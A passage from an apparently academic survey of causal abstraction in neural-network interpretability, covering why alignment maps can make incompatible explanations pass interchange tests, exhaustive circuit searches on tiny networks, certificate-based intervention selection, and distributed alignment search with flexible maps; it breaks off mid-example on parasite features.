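Suppose an action that changes the distribution counts as intervention d. By the last requirement, its results fit the model's graph, so the model predicts exactly these results for some intervention b, perhaps one that replaces every mechanism. If b is added to the interventions under consideration, the action still counts as d, but it also counts as b because the results match. The model must then predict the same results for d and b, so its prediction for d was correct.

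Refutation is possible only if we drop one of the requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues consider accepting only "perfect" interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes. In their version of the cholesterol example, a heart disease score equals 2 × LDL − HDL, plus noise. A model that contains only total cholesterol predicts that raising the average total by 1 raises the average score by 0.5. If someone raises the total by raising LDL, the score rises by 2, which refutes the model. On the circular reading, this change would not count as an intervention on total cholesterol.

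We could also count any action that forces B to 5 as fixing B, whatever else it disturbs. Omar's first attempt at B = 5 would then refute Sofia's model even if A does cause B, so this rule can lead us to reject good models because of clumsy experiments. Or we could count only the simplest way to make each intervention, but the result would then depend on how we measure simplicity.

φ determines which changes to a neural network's activations count as fixing D1. That is the disputed question, since everyone agrees on what it means to overwrite h1 with 1. The lookup table uses hidden states chosen to give the predicted answer, which is Sofia's method. An important difference is that a researcher can write φ down before the test, and a swap from an input that wasn't used to build φ can then fail.

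### A wrong model that passes on two inputs

Even a simple mapping, fixed in advance, can mislead if the inputs are too limited. The earlier puzzle about two inputs that are always equal shows how. In the low-level model, X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3, so X1 determines the output and X2 has no effect on it. The high-level model is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The mapping pairs Y1 with X2, Y2 with X3, and Y3 with X5.

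The only permitted inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), and the interventions fix the intermediate variable Y2 by fixing X3. The first six rows of the table cover every case. The last row adds an input that is not permitted.

| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention | Low-level state (X1 to X5) | Its translation | High-level state (Y1 to Y3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | None | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
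| (0,0) | Fix Y2 at 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0,0) | Fix Y2 at 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1,1) | None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1,1) | Fix Y2 at 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1,1) | Fix Y2 at 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1,0) | None | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two models agree in all six permitted cases, but the mapping wrongly represents X2 as the cause of the output, and this mistake becomes visible on (1,0).

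A stricter definition could catch the error by also allowing interventions on the inputs. Under the high-level model, fixing X2 at 1 while X1 is 0 should change the output to 1, but the actual output stays at 0. But this intervention makes the inputs unequal, a case the claim excluded. If we treat the pair (X1, X2) as a single variable with two values, we can no longer fix X2 alone, and the wrong model passes again.

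Failure on new inputs is not surprising in itself. For any network and any set of inputs, we can describe another network that behaves identically on that set but differently on one other input. Tests on that set alone can't distinguish the two networks, so predictions about other inputs always require an additional assumption.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and regard it as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, but they don't think it defeats their account of implementation. As with the rival circuit M*, they care about being able to control the system and work out what would happen if things were different, and the theorem guarantees that a suitable φ provides this for any algorithm that solves the task. They compare the theorem to results showing that any agent that behaves in a certain way must have a corresponding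 internal structure, which people usually welcome.

They therefore keep implementation as a minimal notion and require more of an explanation. They find it hard to see what more we could demand if we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs in one system at one time. But we almost always also want to know what the system will do on untried inputs or after further training, and tasks rarely have exact boundaries. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child does this with the original XNOR circuit, we should expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. A mapping that has little to do with how the system itself works gives us no reason to expect this.

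In the minimal sense of "implement", any network implements both the original circuit and the regrouped one if it solves the task, represents different inputs differently and has enough capacity. A researcher who reports such an implementation as a discovery about one particular network must therefore mean something stronger.

The guaranteed control also doesn't show that the network performs the circuit's steps. In the enlarged example network, we made the output "different" by choosing a hidden state we already knew would produce it. Doing this for every swap gave us perfect control in terms of a circuit whose steps the network does not perform. The original circuit gives equally perfect control, so we can't use control to choose which of the two to cite.

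Predictions on new inputs can distinguish the original circuit from the regrouped one. Suppose we code the objects as 5 and 7 instead of 0 and 1. We can still match B1 to h1 and h2 in the same way, with B1 = 1 when h1 and h2 are equal. Each distance is now 0 or 2, and the original circuit correctly predicts the network's answer after every swap between these inputs. The regrouped circuit's lookup table has no entries for these inputs, so it can't predict anything about them until someone runs the circuit again and adds the entries.

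The same standard rules out the wrong model in the two-input puzzle, as long as someone tests (1,0). If that input could never occur, Geiger and colleagues would have little reason to reject the model, but anyone who inspected the mechanisms could see that X2 does not affect the output. This disagreement has limited practical importance for neural networks, because researchers can read the weights and can usually run inputs that the network would never receive in use.

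The reply therefore answers the charge that causal abstraction can't support informative claims, but it makes their informativeness depend on the choice of φ and the predictions for new cases rather than on the definition of implementation. Geiger and colleagues do not settle which maps to permit. They see some reason to favor linear maps, but expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks.

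## Experiments on networks small enough to check every explanation

The theorem in the previous section relies on an alignment map that nobody would use in practice, so it doesn't show whether incompatible explanations also pass the usual tests in ordinary trained networks. If a network is small enough, researchers can find out by testing every candidate explanation, so the result doesn't depend on how well they searched.

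Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked every candidate explanation of miniature multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, mainly XOR. Each candidate explanation was a sequence of logic gates, with each gate assigned to a place in the network.

Interpretability researchers look for such explanations in two ways. Some first find a subnetwork, a subset of units and connections that reproduces the behavior on its own, and then work out which gates it contains. (They usually call the subnetwork a "circuit", though that word has so far meant a diagram of gates.) Méloux and colleagues scored this approach by the subnetwork's error and by whether the proposed reading consistently matches the network's computation to the gates. Other researchers start with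 an algorithm, look for a part of the network that fits it, and score the fit by the IIA.

Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several subnetworks made no errors, and a single subnetwork had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms were causally aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm could align with several parts of it.

### A network that two people read differently

A blog post on this work, *Paper Spotlight* (2025), replaces the trained network with one that is simple enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Each unit applies a steep S-shaped function, so its value is almost exactly 0 or 1. After rounding, the network computes:

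h1 = x1, h2 = x2, h3 = AND(x1, x2)

y = 1 if h1 + h2 − 2·h3 is above 1/2, and otherwise y = 0

The post describes two students, Alice and Bob, who both have the weights. Alice defines a1 = h1 − h3, which is 1 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and a2 = h2 − h3, which is 1 when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1. The output is 1 when a1 + a2 is above 1/2, so she concludes that the output is an OR gate. Bob defines b1 = 1 − h3, which is NAND(x1, x2), and b2 = h1 + h2 − h3, which is OR(x1, x2). The output is 1 when b1 + b2 is above 3/2, so he concludes that the output is an AND gate.

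Interchange interventions can't distinguish Alice's explanation from Bob's. An invertible linear map takes the hidden layer to the coordinates (a1, a2, h3). If we replace a1 in these coordinates with its value on another input, the output is the OR of the new a1 and the old a2, as Alice predicts. The same works for Bob with the coordinates (b1, b2, h1). Both explanations have an IIA of 100%, even for combinations of values that no input produces, and neither needs the lookup table from the vacuity theorem.

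*Paper Spotlight* concludes that the choice of true mechanism is subjective. The example supports a weaker claim, because a stricter criterion, constructive abstraction on the original units, is met by Bob's model but not Alice's. This criterion requires a separate group of units for each high-level variable. Bob can read NAND from h3 and OR from h1 and h2, and his model then passes every swap. Alice needs two groups that each reveal whether one particular input is 1 and the other 0. No single unit reveals this, so each group needs at least two units, and there are only three. The two models therefore tie only if the researcher may change coordinates, which is often necessary in trained networks.

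### Which kinds of non-uniqueness matter

Some explanations differ only in their labels. If Bob calls h3 = 1 "true" instead of "false", his NAND becomes an AND and his last gate becomes "OR and not AND", but he is still making the same claims about the network. A model with k yes-or-no variables has 2^k versions that differ only in labels, so a raw count of explanations can greatly exaggerate how many differ in substance.

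Alice's and Bob's readings differ in more than labels. Two readings are relabellings of each other only if the intermediate values in one determine those in the other. Alice's variables distinguish (0,1) from (1,0) but have the same values on (0,0) as on (1,1), where a1 and a2 are both 0. Bob's variables distinguish (0,0) from (1,1) but have the same values on (0,1) as on (1,0). Alice would therefore say that the network computes which of the two inputs is on before it produces its output, and Bob would disagree.

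Finding one algorithm in two places can be as harmless as a change of labels. If a later layer copies h3 unchanged, NAND can correctly be located in either layer. But Bob's algorithm shows how locations can conflict. He can read OR from h1 and h2 directly, or from the combination h1 + h2 − h3, and both versions pass every swap. Copying h3 from the input (1,1) into a run on (1,0) makes the hidden state (1, 0, 1), which means OR = 1 on the first reading and OR = 0 on the second. Both predict the right output, 0, because NAND is 0 either way, but a researcher monitoring OR would get opposite results from the two.

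Redundancy is often the reason that several subnetworks produce the same behavior. The hand-built network has seven connections with non-zero weights, so it has 2^7 = 128 subnetworks if removing a connection means setting its contribution to 0. Only the complete network computes XOR. Without h1 it gets (1,0) wrong, without h2 it gets (0,1) wrong, and h3 needs both its inputs to correct the answer to (1,1).

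Suppose we add a fourth unit, h4, that is an exact copy of h3 and has the same effect on the output. There are now ten connections and 1,024 subnetworks, of which 15 compute XOR. If we ignore connections that have no effect, only three distinct subnetworks remain: one with h3, one with h4 and one with both. All three contain the same algorithm, so the choice doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. It does matter for a claim such as "the network needs h3", which is true of the first subnetwork and false of the whole network.

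With the copy present, the two kinds of test also give different results. The subnetwork with h3 alone makes no errors, but h3 alone is no longer a valid location for NAND in the whole network. On the input (1,1), setting h3 to 0 should change the answer to 1, but the answer stays at 0 because h4 is still 1, so a swap has to replace both units together.

Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the goal is to predict or control a network. Any of the explanations that pass can serve that purpose, at least for the inputs and interventions on which they agree. Méloux and colleagues do see a problem with having multiple explanations if interpretability is supposed to provide understanding, as in the conflict between Alice and Bob.

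### Effects of network size, task and training

Méloux and colleagues still found the problem when they made the networks larger, trained them for longer, added noise or trained them on several tasks at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes in its summary of their work that the number of valid explanations rose sharply with network size.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also used small perceptrons with Boolean tasks, to examine which conditions produce many equivalent subnetworks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more of them. Training methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness, while task complexity was a strong predictor of it. With simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, but the number of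 redundant subnetworks increased. The number of explanations can therefore depend on whether one counts pathways or subnetworks.

Only a complete search can establish that no other candidate passes. Common search methods can miss valid subnetworks even in tiny networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with three hidden units that compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x) and x. The output is the first minus the second plus the third, which equals x. On inputs from 0 to 1, the first unit alone gives the right output, and so does the third. But a method that starts with the whole network and removes one unit at a time finds neither. Removing the first unit changes the output to 0, removing the second changes it to 2x, and removing the third changes it to 0. Because every removal changes the output, the method stops and returns all three units as necessary.

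How well the two one-unit subnetworks explain the network also depends on which inputs are tested. At x = −1, the third unit still gives −1, while the first gives 0. A single test outside the original range is therefore enough to rule out one of the two explanations, although both were perfect within that range.

The results of a complete search of a tiny network may not apply to a large one. But one small counterexample is enough to refute the claim that passing the usual tests guarantees a unique explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also provides some evidence from larger models. It examined Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that a search method given different inputs returned structurally different but functionally interchangeable subnetworks. This looks more like the harmless redundancy of h3 and h4 than the conflict between Alice and Bob.

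### Attempts to pick a winner

If several subnetworks answer every input correctly, stricter tests might still favor one of them. Other researchers tested this on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two units each, after enumerating all its subnetworks. Several subnetworks were correct on all four inputs, and many of those did not contain one another. Choosing the simplest didn't narrow them down to one, because some had the same number of connections in different arrangements.

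Adding noise to the inputs and scaling them up, for example from (0,1) to (0,10), also did little to separate the two best candidates. The researchers then trained a second network without noise. Its subnetworks differed more, but their ranking depended on the test, with one candidate more robust to noise and another better on unfamiliar inputs. Oddly, some subnetworks meant to explain the full network did better than it under noise.

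When the researchers changed units shared with the full network, keeping to values that the units normally take, one candidate's output followed the full network's slightly more closely than its rival's did. Extreme values were less informative because most candidates passed, probably due to the units' S-shaped function being almost flat at those values. But setting units outside the subnetwork to extreme values disrupted every candidate's match with the full network, so the excluded units did matter.

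The clearest result came from moving whole blocks of activations between runs. The researchers copied the activations of each candidate's subnetwork into a run on a different input to see whether this restored the right answer, and replaced those activations to see whether this destroyed it. Several candidates had perfect scores on both tests. The researchers then did the same with everything outside the subnetwork, which should have no influence if the explanation is complete. One candidate scored highest on this test, but it came in several versions with the same units and different connections, and all of them had identical scores.

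This evidence comes from only one task and a handful of networks, but it suggests that researchers should test the part of the network that an explanation leaves out as much as the part it includes.

### Running only the interventions on which candidates disagree

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) ask whether the remaining candidates still disagree about any intervention the researcher cares about. If they don't, it may not matter which candidate is right, so the researcher may not need to rank them and choose one.

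Their method, interventional separation selection, starts with a version space, which is the set of all candidate models that fit the observations so far. A separating intervention is one for which at least two of these candidates predict different results. Each intervention has a cost, such as the number of variables it changes, and the researcher sets a maximum cost, the radius R. The method then repeats three steps:

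1. Find the cheapest separating intervention within the radius.
2. Carry it out on the network.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted a different result.

It stops when no intervention within the radius separates any two of the survivors. If no candidate survives, the whole set is refuted.

Khanzadeh and colleagues test this on images of three handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large one selects the right. The correct answer is 1 if the selected digit is large. In the simpler version of the task, each digit is red or green. In all the images the researcher observes, large digits are red and small ones are green.

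The network has one internal yes-or-no unit for each digit, and the output depends only on these three units. So the open question is what each unit responds to. The observed images show that it gives 1 for large red digits and 0 for small green ones. They contain no small red or large green digits, which leaves four possibilities for each unit:

| The unit responds to | Small green | Small red | Large green | Large red |
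|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Color | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three digits there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidates. Suppose that the image shows a large red pointer, a small green left digit and a large red right digit, and that the network in fact reads only color. The elimination can then go like this:

| Intervention | Network's answer | What the answer settles | Candidates left |
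|---|---|---|---|
| Recolor the right digit green | 0 | Right unit gives 0 for large green | 32 |
| Swap the right digit for a small red one | 1 | Right unit gives 1 for small red | 16 |
| Recolor the pointer green | 0 | Pointer unit gives 0 for large green | 8 |
| Swap the pointer for a small red digit | 1 | Pointer unit gives 1 for small red | 4 |
| Recolor the pointer green and the left digit red | 1 | Left unit gives 1 for small red | 2 |
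| Recolor the pointer green and swap the left digit for a large green one | 0 | Left unit gives 0 for large green | 1 |

The pointer normally selects the right digit, which hides the left unit's effect, so the last two interventions change two digits. The earlier answers have already shown that a green pointer selects the left digit. A network that relies on shape would have given the opposite answer to each of the first four interventions.

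If the researcher only cares about changing one variable at a time (R = 1), the method stops after the fourth step with four candidates left. They give conflicting accounts of the left unit but the same result for any change to one variable, because no such change both edits the left digit and makes the pointer select it. The non-uniqueness is therefore harmless for single changes, though changing two variables at once could expose the difference.

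### What the certificate guarantees

Khanzadeh and colleagues call the result at the stopping point a certificate, and its proof is short. If the true model is among the initial candidates, it is never eliminated, because it predicts every answer correctly. The candidates left at the end all make the same predictions for every intervention within the radius, so they all match the true model there. Each separating intervention eliminates at least one candidate, so the process must end if there are finitely many.

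The researcher can check the stopping condition without knowing which model is true, since it depends only on the survivors' predictions. How the researcher chose the interventions doesn't matter either, though a bad choice means more interventions are needed. Six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^6 = 64 cases, so no method is guaranteed to separate 64 candidates with fewer than six interventions. In the experiments with the three-digit task and R = 2, the method never needed more than six image edits.

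More observations of the same kind can't replace the interventions. Suppose two models fit all the observed data but disagree on a share d of the possible interventions. Wherever they disagree, any model a researcher reports must disagree with at least one of them. The reported model therefore disagrees with one of the two on at least d/2 of the interventions, and it is wrong on all of those if that one is correct. For the 64 candidates and R = 2, this lower limit averages 36%, however many images the researcher collects.

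Searching for a separating intervention can be computationally hard. Even for simple yes-or-no models, deciding whether one exists below a given cost is NP-complete, though the search is manageable if each intervention can change only a few variables. The search must also cover the whole version space, because agreement among a sample of the candidates doesn't guarantee that the others agree.

### Colored digits with continuous values

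The main experiments use continuous values. Each digit's hue can be anything from green (0) to red (1), each internal unit has a value between −1 and 1, and the network outputs a probability. In the observed images, large digits have hues from 0.75 to 1 and small digits from 0 to 0.25.

Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. Khanzadeh and colleagues then changed one digit at a time, by recoloring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of these edits. Labels based only on hue differ from the shape-based ones about as often, so the networks had learned to rely on hue. When one in ten training digits had a random hue, the error rate on edits fell to 3% for networks trained on 60,000 images.

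To test the certificates, the researchers built 18 networks with one internal unit per digit. They trained nine on the task, with hue matching size 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. They planted abstractions in six others by training each unit to compute a known mixture of shape and hue in randomly chosen proportions, so the correct explanation was known in advance. They built the last three so that no candidate was correct.

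For each network, the researchers recorded 3,000 observed images and then examined 10 images individually. A candidate specifies 72 values, one for each combination of three digits, two sizes and twelve hues. The observed image fixes three of them, and the recordings at most narrow down the other 69, so there are infinitely many candidates. The researchers can't list them, but they can compute the highest and lowest output that the remaining candidates allow for each intervention. The method stops when the highest and lowest outputs differ by at most 0.05 for every intervention.

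With R = 0.5, where the cost of recoloring is the change in hue, this took an average of 13.6 image edits out of about 212 possible ones. The total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for choosing edits at random until the same stopping condition held. With R = 1, the method took 37.6 edits out of about 757.

The researchers then checked each certificate by running every permitted intervention on the network. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the images from the 15 trained and planted networks, and the certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs on those images. For the other 4%, the limits set from the recordings were too narrow for some digit's values, usually because of unusual handwriting, and 12% of the certificates for these images were wrong.

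The version with only red and green could be checked exactly, without a tolerance, on 50 networks with 50 images each. All 53,496 runs in which the true model was among the candidates gave a correct certificate. Twenty of these networks had planted abstractions, with each unit trained to follow one of the four rows in the table above, and the method recovered the planted rows for 98% of the images. In the remaining cases, the network departed from its training target, and the certificate correctly described what the network did instead.

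### When none of the candidates is true

In the networks without a correct candidate, the pointer's internal unit has no effect on the answer. Information about the pointer reaches the output through a second path that bypasses the unit. In the red-and-green version, the unit correctly encodes the pointer's size for 99% of digits whose color doesn't match their size, while the second path depends on color. A probe on the unit would therefore wrongly suggest that the network classifies the pointer by shape.

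If the researcher only edits images, the method gives correct certificates for these networks, because each network has a candidate that predicts its response to every edit. The certificates can be wrong if the researcher can also set the internal units directly. Every candidate predicts that flipping the pointer's unit makes the network select the other digit. The method tests only predictions on which candidates disagree, so it never tests this one.

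This mistake can lead to others. In the example above, the method could flip the pointer's unit, instead of editing the image, to make the network select the left digit. The flip has no effect, and the network continues to answer 1 based on the right digit. The method treats these answers as evidence about the left digit and concludes that the left unit responds to either shape or color, although it responds only to color.

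In the continuous version with R = 1, 97% of the runs that included changes to internal units ended with a wrong certificate of this kind. Nothing in the run indicated a problem, because the survivors agreed just as they would have if one of them had been true. Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore add a validation phase, which compares the survivors' predictions with the network's answers on up to 20 randomly chosen interventions. This refuted 69% of the wrong certificates in this version and 93% in the red-and-green version with R = 2.

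Twenty checks are too few if errors are rare. If the surviving candidates are wrong about 5% of the interventions, 20 random checks miss every error 36% of the time, and it takes about 60 to reduce this to 5%. Random probing from the start is safer because it also tests predictions the candidates share, and it refuted the candidates in 97% of the runs on these networks. But on the trained and planted networks it needed almost 50 times as many interventions as the targeted method. The targeted method is efficient because it doesn't test what the candidates have in common, which also makes it unreliable when a shared assumption is false.

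Khanzadeh and colleagues also knew which unit to examine for each digit, because they had built the networks with one unit per digit. In most trained networks, a researcher first has to find a mapping from activations to variables. Every candidate includes that mapping, so if it is wrong, the candidates share the error and can still agree with each other.

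## Experiments that train the mapping on larger networks

In an ordinary trained network, a variable may be spread over hundreds of units. There are too many possible mappings to try each one, so researchers usually find the mapping by training it.

### Distributed alignment search

The standard method is distributed alignment search, or DAS, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced. The researcher first chooses a high-level model, the variables to test, the layer in which to look for them, and how many coordinates each variable gets. The alignment map φ starts as a random rotation of that layer's activations. The search then repeats four steps:

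1. Draw a base input and a source input.
2. Swap the chosen variable's value in the high-level model and note the answer.
3. Make the same swap in the network, using the variable's rotated coordinates.
4. Adjust φ slightly, so that the network gives the noted answer a higher probability.

The network's weights stay fixed while φ is trained. The researcher should then compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs, because φ has many adjustable parameters and could overfit the pairs it was trained on. For example, a rotation of 768 units, the size of a layer in BERT, has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 adjustable parameters.

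If a variable gets a single coordinate, φ assigns it one direction v of length 1, and the swap is

new state = base state + ⟨v, source state − base state⟩ · v

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. So the swap measures how far apart the two states are along v and then moves the base by that distance along v. The direction v does two jobs. It reads a difference between the inputs, and it writes a change into the network.

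As Sutter and colleagues point out, a good fit to the final answers counts as sufficient evidence of an abstraction in this search. The search does not test whether v holds the variable's value.

### First results

The first test used the task of comparing two pairs, with random vectors as the objects instead of 0s and 1s. In a network with 16 units per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first hidden layer for the circuit that computes B1 and B2 (whether each pair matches). A search through groups of whole units reached at most 60%. DAS reached only 57% in the second layer and 50%, which is chance, in the third. An alternative model, whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object, scored between 49% and 55% in every layer. These scores are the best of three runs and come from the training pairs, so they could overstate how well the successful rotations would work on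 new pairs.

The researchers then applied a second rotation to only the coordinates they had found for "the first pair matches", and could not find the first object there (IIA was about 51%). So the network seems to have computed the relation and dropped the objects.

A version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another gave the opposite result. The two sentences differed by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100% for the variable "the first word implies the second", but the second rotation recovered the identity of the words from the same coordinates, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. *Finding Alignments* concludes that the layer held the two words side by side. An IIA of 100% for a relation therefore doesn't show that the network has already computed the relation at that layer, since a later layer may compute it.

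In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues extended the method to a much larger network, the 7-billion-parameter language model Alpaca. Alpaca's task was to say whether a price lies between two bounds, and the best-fitting high-level models had a yes-or-no variable for each bound.

### More flexible maps

All of this work limited φ to rotations. Sutter and colleagues, whose theorem says that an unrestricted φ can match almost any algorithm, wanted to know whether such maps can be learned in practice. They compared three kinds. The identity map leaves the activations as they are and assigns whole units to each variable. The second kind is a rotation. (Strictly, it is an orthogonal matrix, which may also reflect.) The third is a reversible network, which splits the activations into two halves, x1 and x2, and computes

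y1 = x1 + F(x2), y2 = x2 + G(y1)

where F and G are small neural networks. However complicated F and G are, one can undo the step by subtracting G(y1) from y2 and then F(x2) from y1. Stacking more of these layers, or making F and G larger, gives a more flexible φ that is still invertible.

On the pair-comparing task, the layers where B1 and B2 appeared to be located depended on the kind of map. The identity map generally did worst. Rotations reproduced the original pattern, with a much lower IIA in the third layer, which on its own would suggest that B1 and B2 exist in the first layer and have merged into the answer by the third. But a reversible network with ten layers scored close to 100% in all three hidden layers, on pairs it hadn't been trained on.

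That comparison doesn't tell us which map is right, because nobody knows what the trained network really computes. A second task comes closer to settling it. Let L, M and R say whether the left, middle and right pairs of objects match. The correct answer is

(L and M) or (M and R)

which is always the same as M and (L or R). One algorithm has the intermediate variables "L and M" and "M and R", and the other has M and "L or R". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow the first algorithm under interchange interventions and another to follow the second, so they knew which variables each network had been made to encode.

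With the identity map and with rotations, the algorithm that the network had been trained to follow scored about 100% in the layer used for the training. The other algorithm scored about 75% in the first network and about 65% in the second. With a reversible network as φ, both algorithms scored close to 100%, so this more flexible map, unlike the simple ones, couldn't pick out the right algorithm. However, this test favors simple maps, because the training had put each variable into its own group of units. If a network stored its variables in a more tangled form, a rotation might miss the right algorithm too.

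### High scores in networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues next applied the same search to untrained perceptrons with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because it assumes a network that solves the task. With the most flexible maps, the IIA for the circuit with B1 and B2 still exceeded 80%.

*Finding Alignments* had already reported a milder version of this. Rotations could not raise the IIA of small random networks above chance, but they could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The researchers took the failure in small networks as a sign that DAS can't construct new behavior out of random structure, but that conclusion holds for rotations of small layers and doesn't extend to reversible networks.

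The results for language models are more striking. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and swapped half of the coordinates in a middle layer. The task is to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The high-level model uses one yes-or-no variable to record whether the second half of the text starts with the first name or the second, then answers with the other name.

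Only the two larger models learn the task, but with a reversible network as φ, the IIA was almost perfect for untrained models of all four sizes. The search for φ also succeeded on the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task, though less well than on the same models before training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that small models' hidden states bunch together late in training, which would make it harder to distinguish the inputs using φ.

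A network that gives wrong answers cannot exactly match an algorithm that gives right ones, because swapping an input with itself leaves the wrong answer in place. But with n inputs, only n of the n² pairs consist of an input and itself. A network that was wrong on all of 1,000 inputs could therefore still have an IIA of up to 99.9%.

In all the other pairs, φ can produce the algorithm's answer itself. Suppose the base and the source are different sentences with the same order of names. The algorithm's answer is then the correct completion of the base, which an untrained model has no way of finding. If the swap produces it, φ must have learned to identify the sentence from its hidden state and map it to a new state that leads to the right name. Measuring the network's ordinary accuracy is an easy way to detect this. An IIA well above that accuracy is a warning sign, and even rotations sometimes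 produced such a gap.

The 410M model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer reversible network gave an IIA near 100% at every stage of training, including the start. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached 100% only later. Rotations came close to 100% only at the end, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify trusting the rotations for this reason, though they share the intuition.

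### New names and failed searches

In those experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another, the search on the untrained 410M model failed. On the fully trained 410M model, the reversible network still scored 100% and rotations did reasonably well. So the flexible map had relied on familiar names in the untrained model, but generalized to new names in the trained one.

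This is the most encouraging result for using flexible maps, because a simple change to the test separated a model that can do the task from one that can't. But the evidence comes from one task and one model size, and it doesn't show that the map identifies the right algorithm in a model that passes.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. The rival model that copies the first object scored about 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem implies that some φ should make it fit. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the perceptron loses the information. No two of 1,280,000 random inputs had the same hidden state, and ten repetitions gave the same result. They then trained φ on only 1,000 examples and reached an IIA of over 99% on those examples. With the full training set of 1,280,000, the IIA never rose above 55%, even on the training data.

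The reversible network therefore seems to have been too small to learn the complicated map that this algorithm needs, probably because recovering the first object requires φ to magnify differences that the network has almost erased. In the third layer, the hidden states of the closest pairs of inputs that agreed on both B1 and B2 were about 45 times closer together than those of the closest pairs that disagreed on at least one.

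The network probably doesn't use a copy of the first object, but the failed search doesn't establish this. In one of five other training runs of the 410M Pythia model, the search found no good φ even though the model had learned the name task, probably because φ had been poorly trained. A search can also fail only because it is stopped too early. For an untrained 31M model, the error stayed level between 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly dropped.

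### The dispute over unused directions

Rotations can mislead too, for a reason that has nothing to do with their flexibility. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) called the problem an interpretability illusion, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A network with three hidden units is enough to show it. For an input number x, let

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, output = 2·h2 + h3

The output is always x. The first unit has no effect on it, the second is always 0, and the third alone determines it.

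Now let v point halfway between h1 and h2, so v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the two states differ by 4 in h1, so the swap adds 2 to both h1 and h2. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the source's value. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%. This would suggest that the network keeps x in the direction v, but the swap does not change h3. It reads the difference from h1, which has no effect on the output, and uses it to change h2, which is normally inactive.

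As Sutter and colleagues summarize the dispute in *Parasite Features*, Makelov and colleagues consider such a result unfaithful because it exploits the null space, the directions in which a change does not affect the output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a good representation can lie partly in the null space of later layers. For example, suppose a network stores x in two units, so that the state is (x, x), and only the second unit affects the output. The direction (1, 1)/√2 reasonably describes where the network stores x, even though the first unit has no effect on the output.

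The reply seems right that the null space isn't the problem. The two examples differ in whether the network can reach the swapped state by itself. In the second, the swap from x = 5 into x = 1 produces the state (5, 5), which the network also reaches when x = 5. In the first, the swap produces (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. One might therefore accept a swap only if it produces a state that the network could reach in ordinary use. That rule would reject the first example and keep the second, but it doesn't catch every misleading swap.

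### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe a broader class of cases, called parasite features, and treat Makelov's illusions as a special case. A parasite feature needs two directions in a layer. The discriminative direction separates the inputs into two classes, such as sentences about a man and sentences about a woman. The steering direction changes the output in a predictable way, for example from a singular verb to a plural one. If the two are causally unrelated in the network and φ joins them, a swap can make it look as if the first controls the second. Unlike the silent unit above, the steering direction may be one the network routinely uses for other inputs.

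Their motivating example is a language model that chooses verbs correctly and has one extra unit, g, with no outgoing connections. The unit is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. Let n be the value along the direction that controls the verb, where negative values give "is" and positive values give "are". n is −1 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter".

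We can choose the new coordinates

z1 = g, z2 = n − 1.5g

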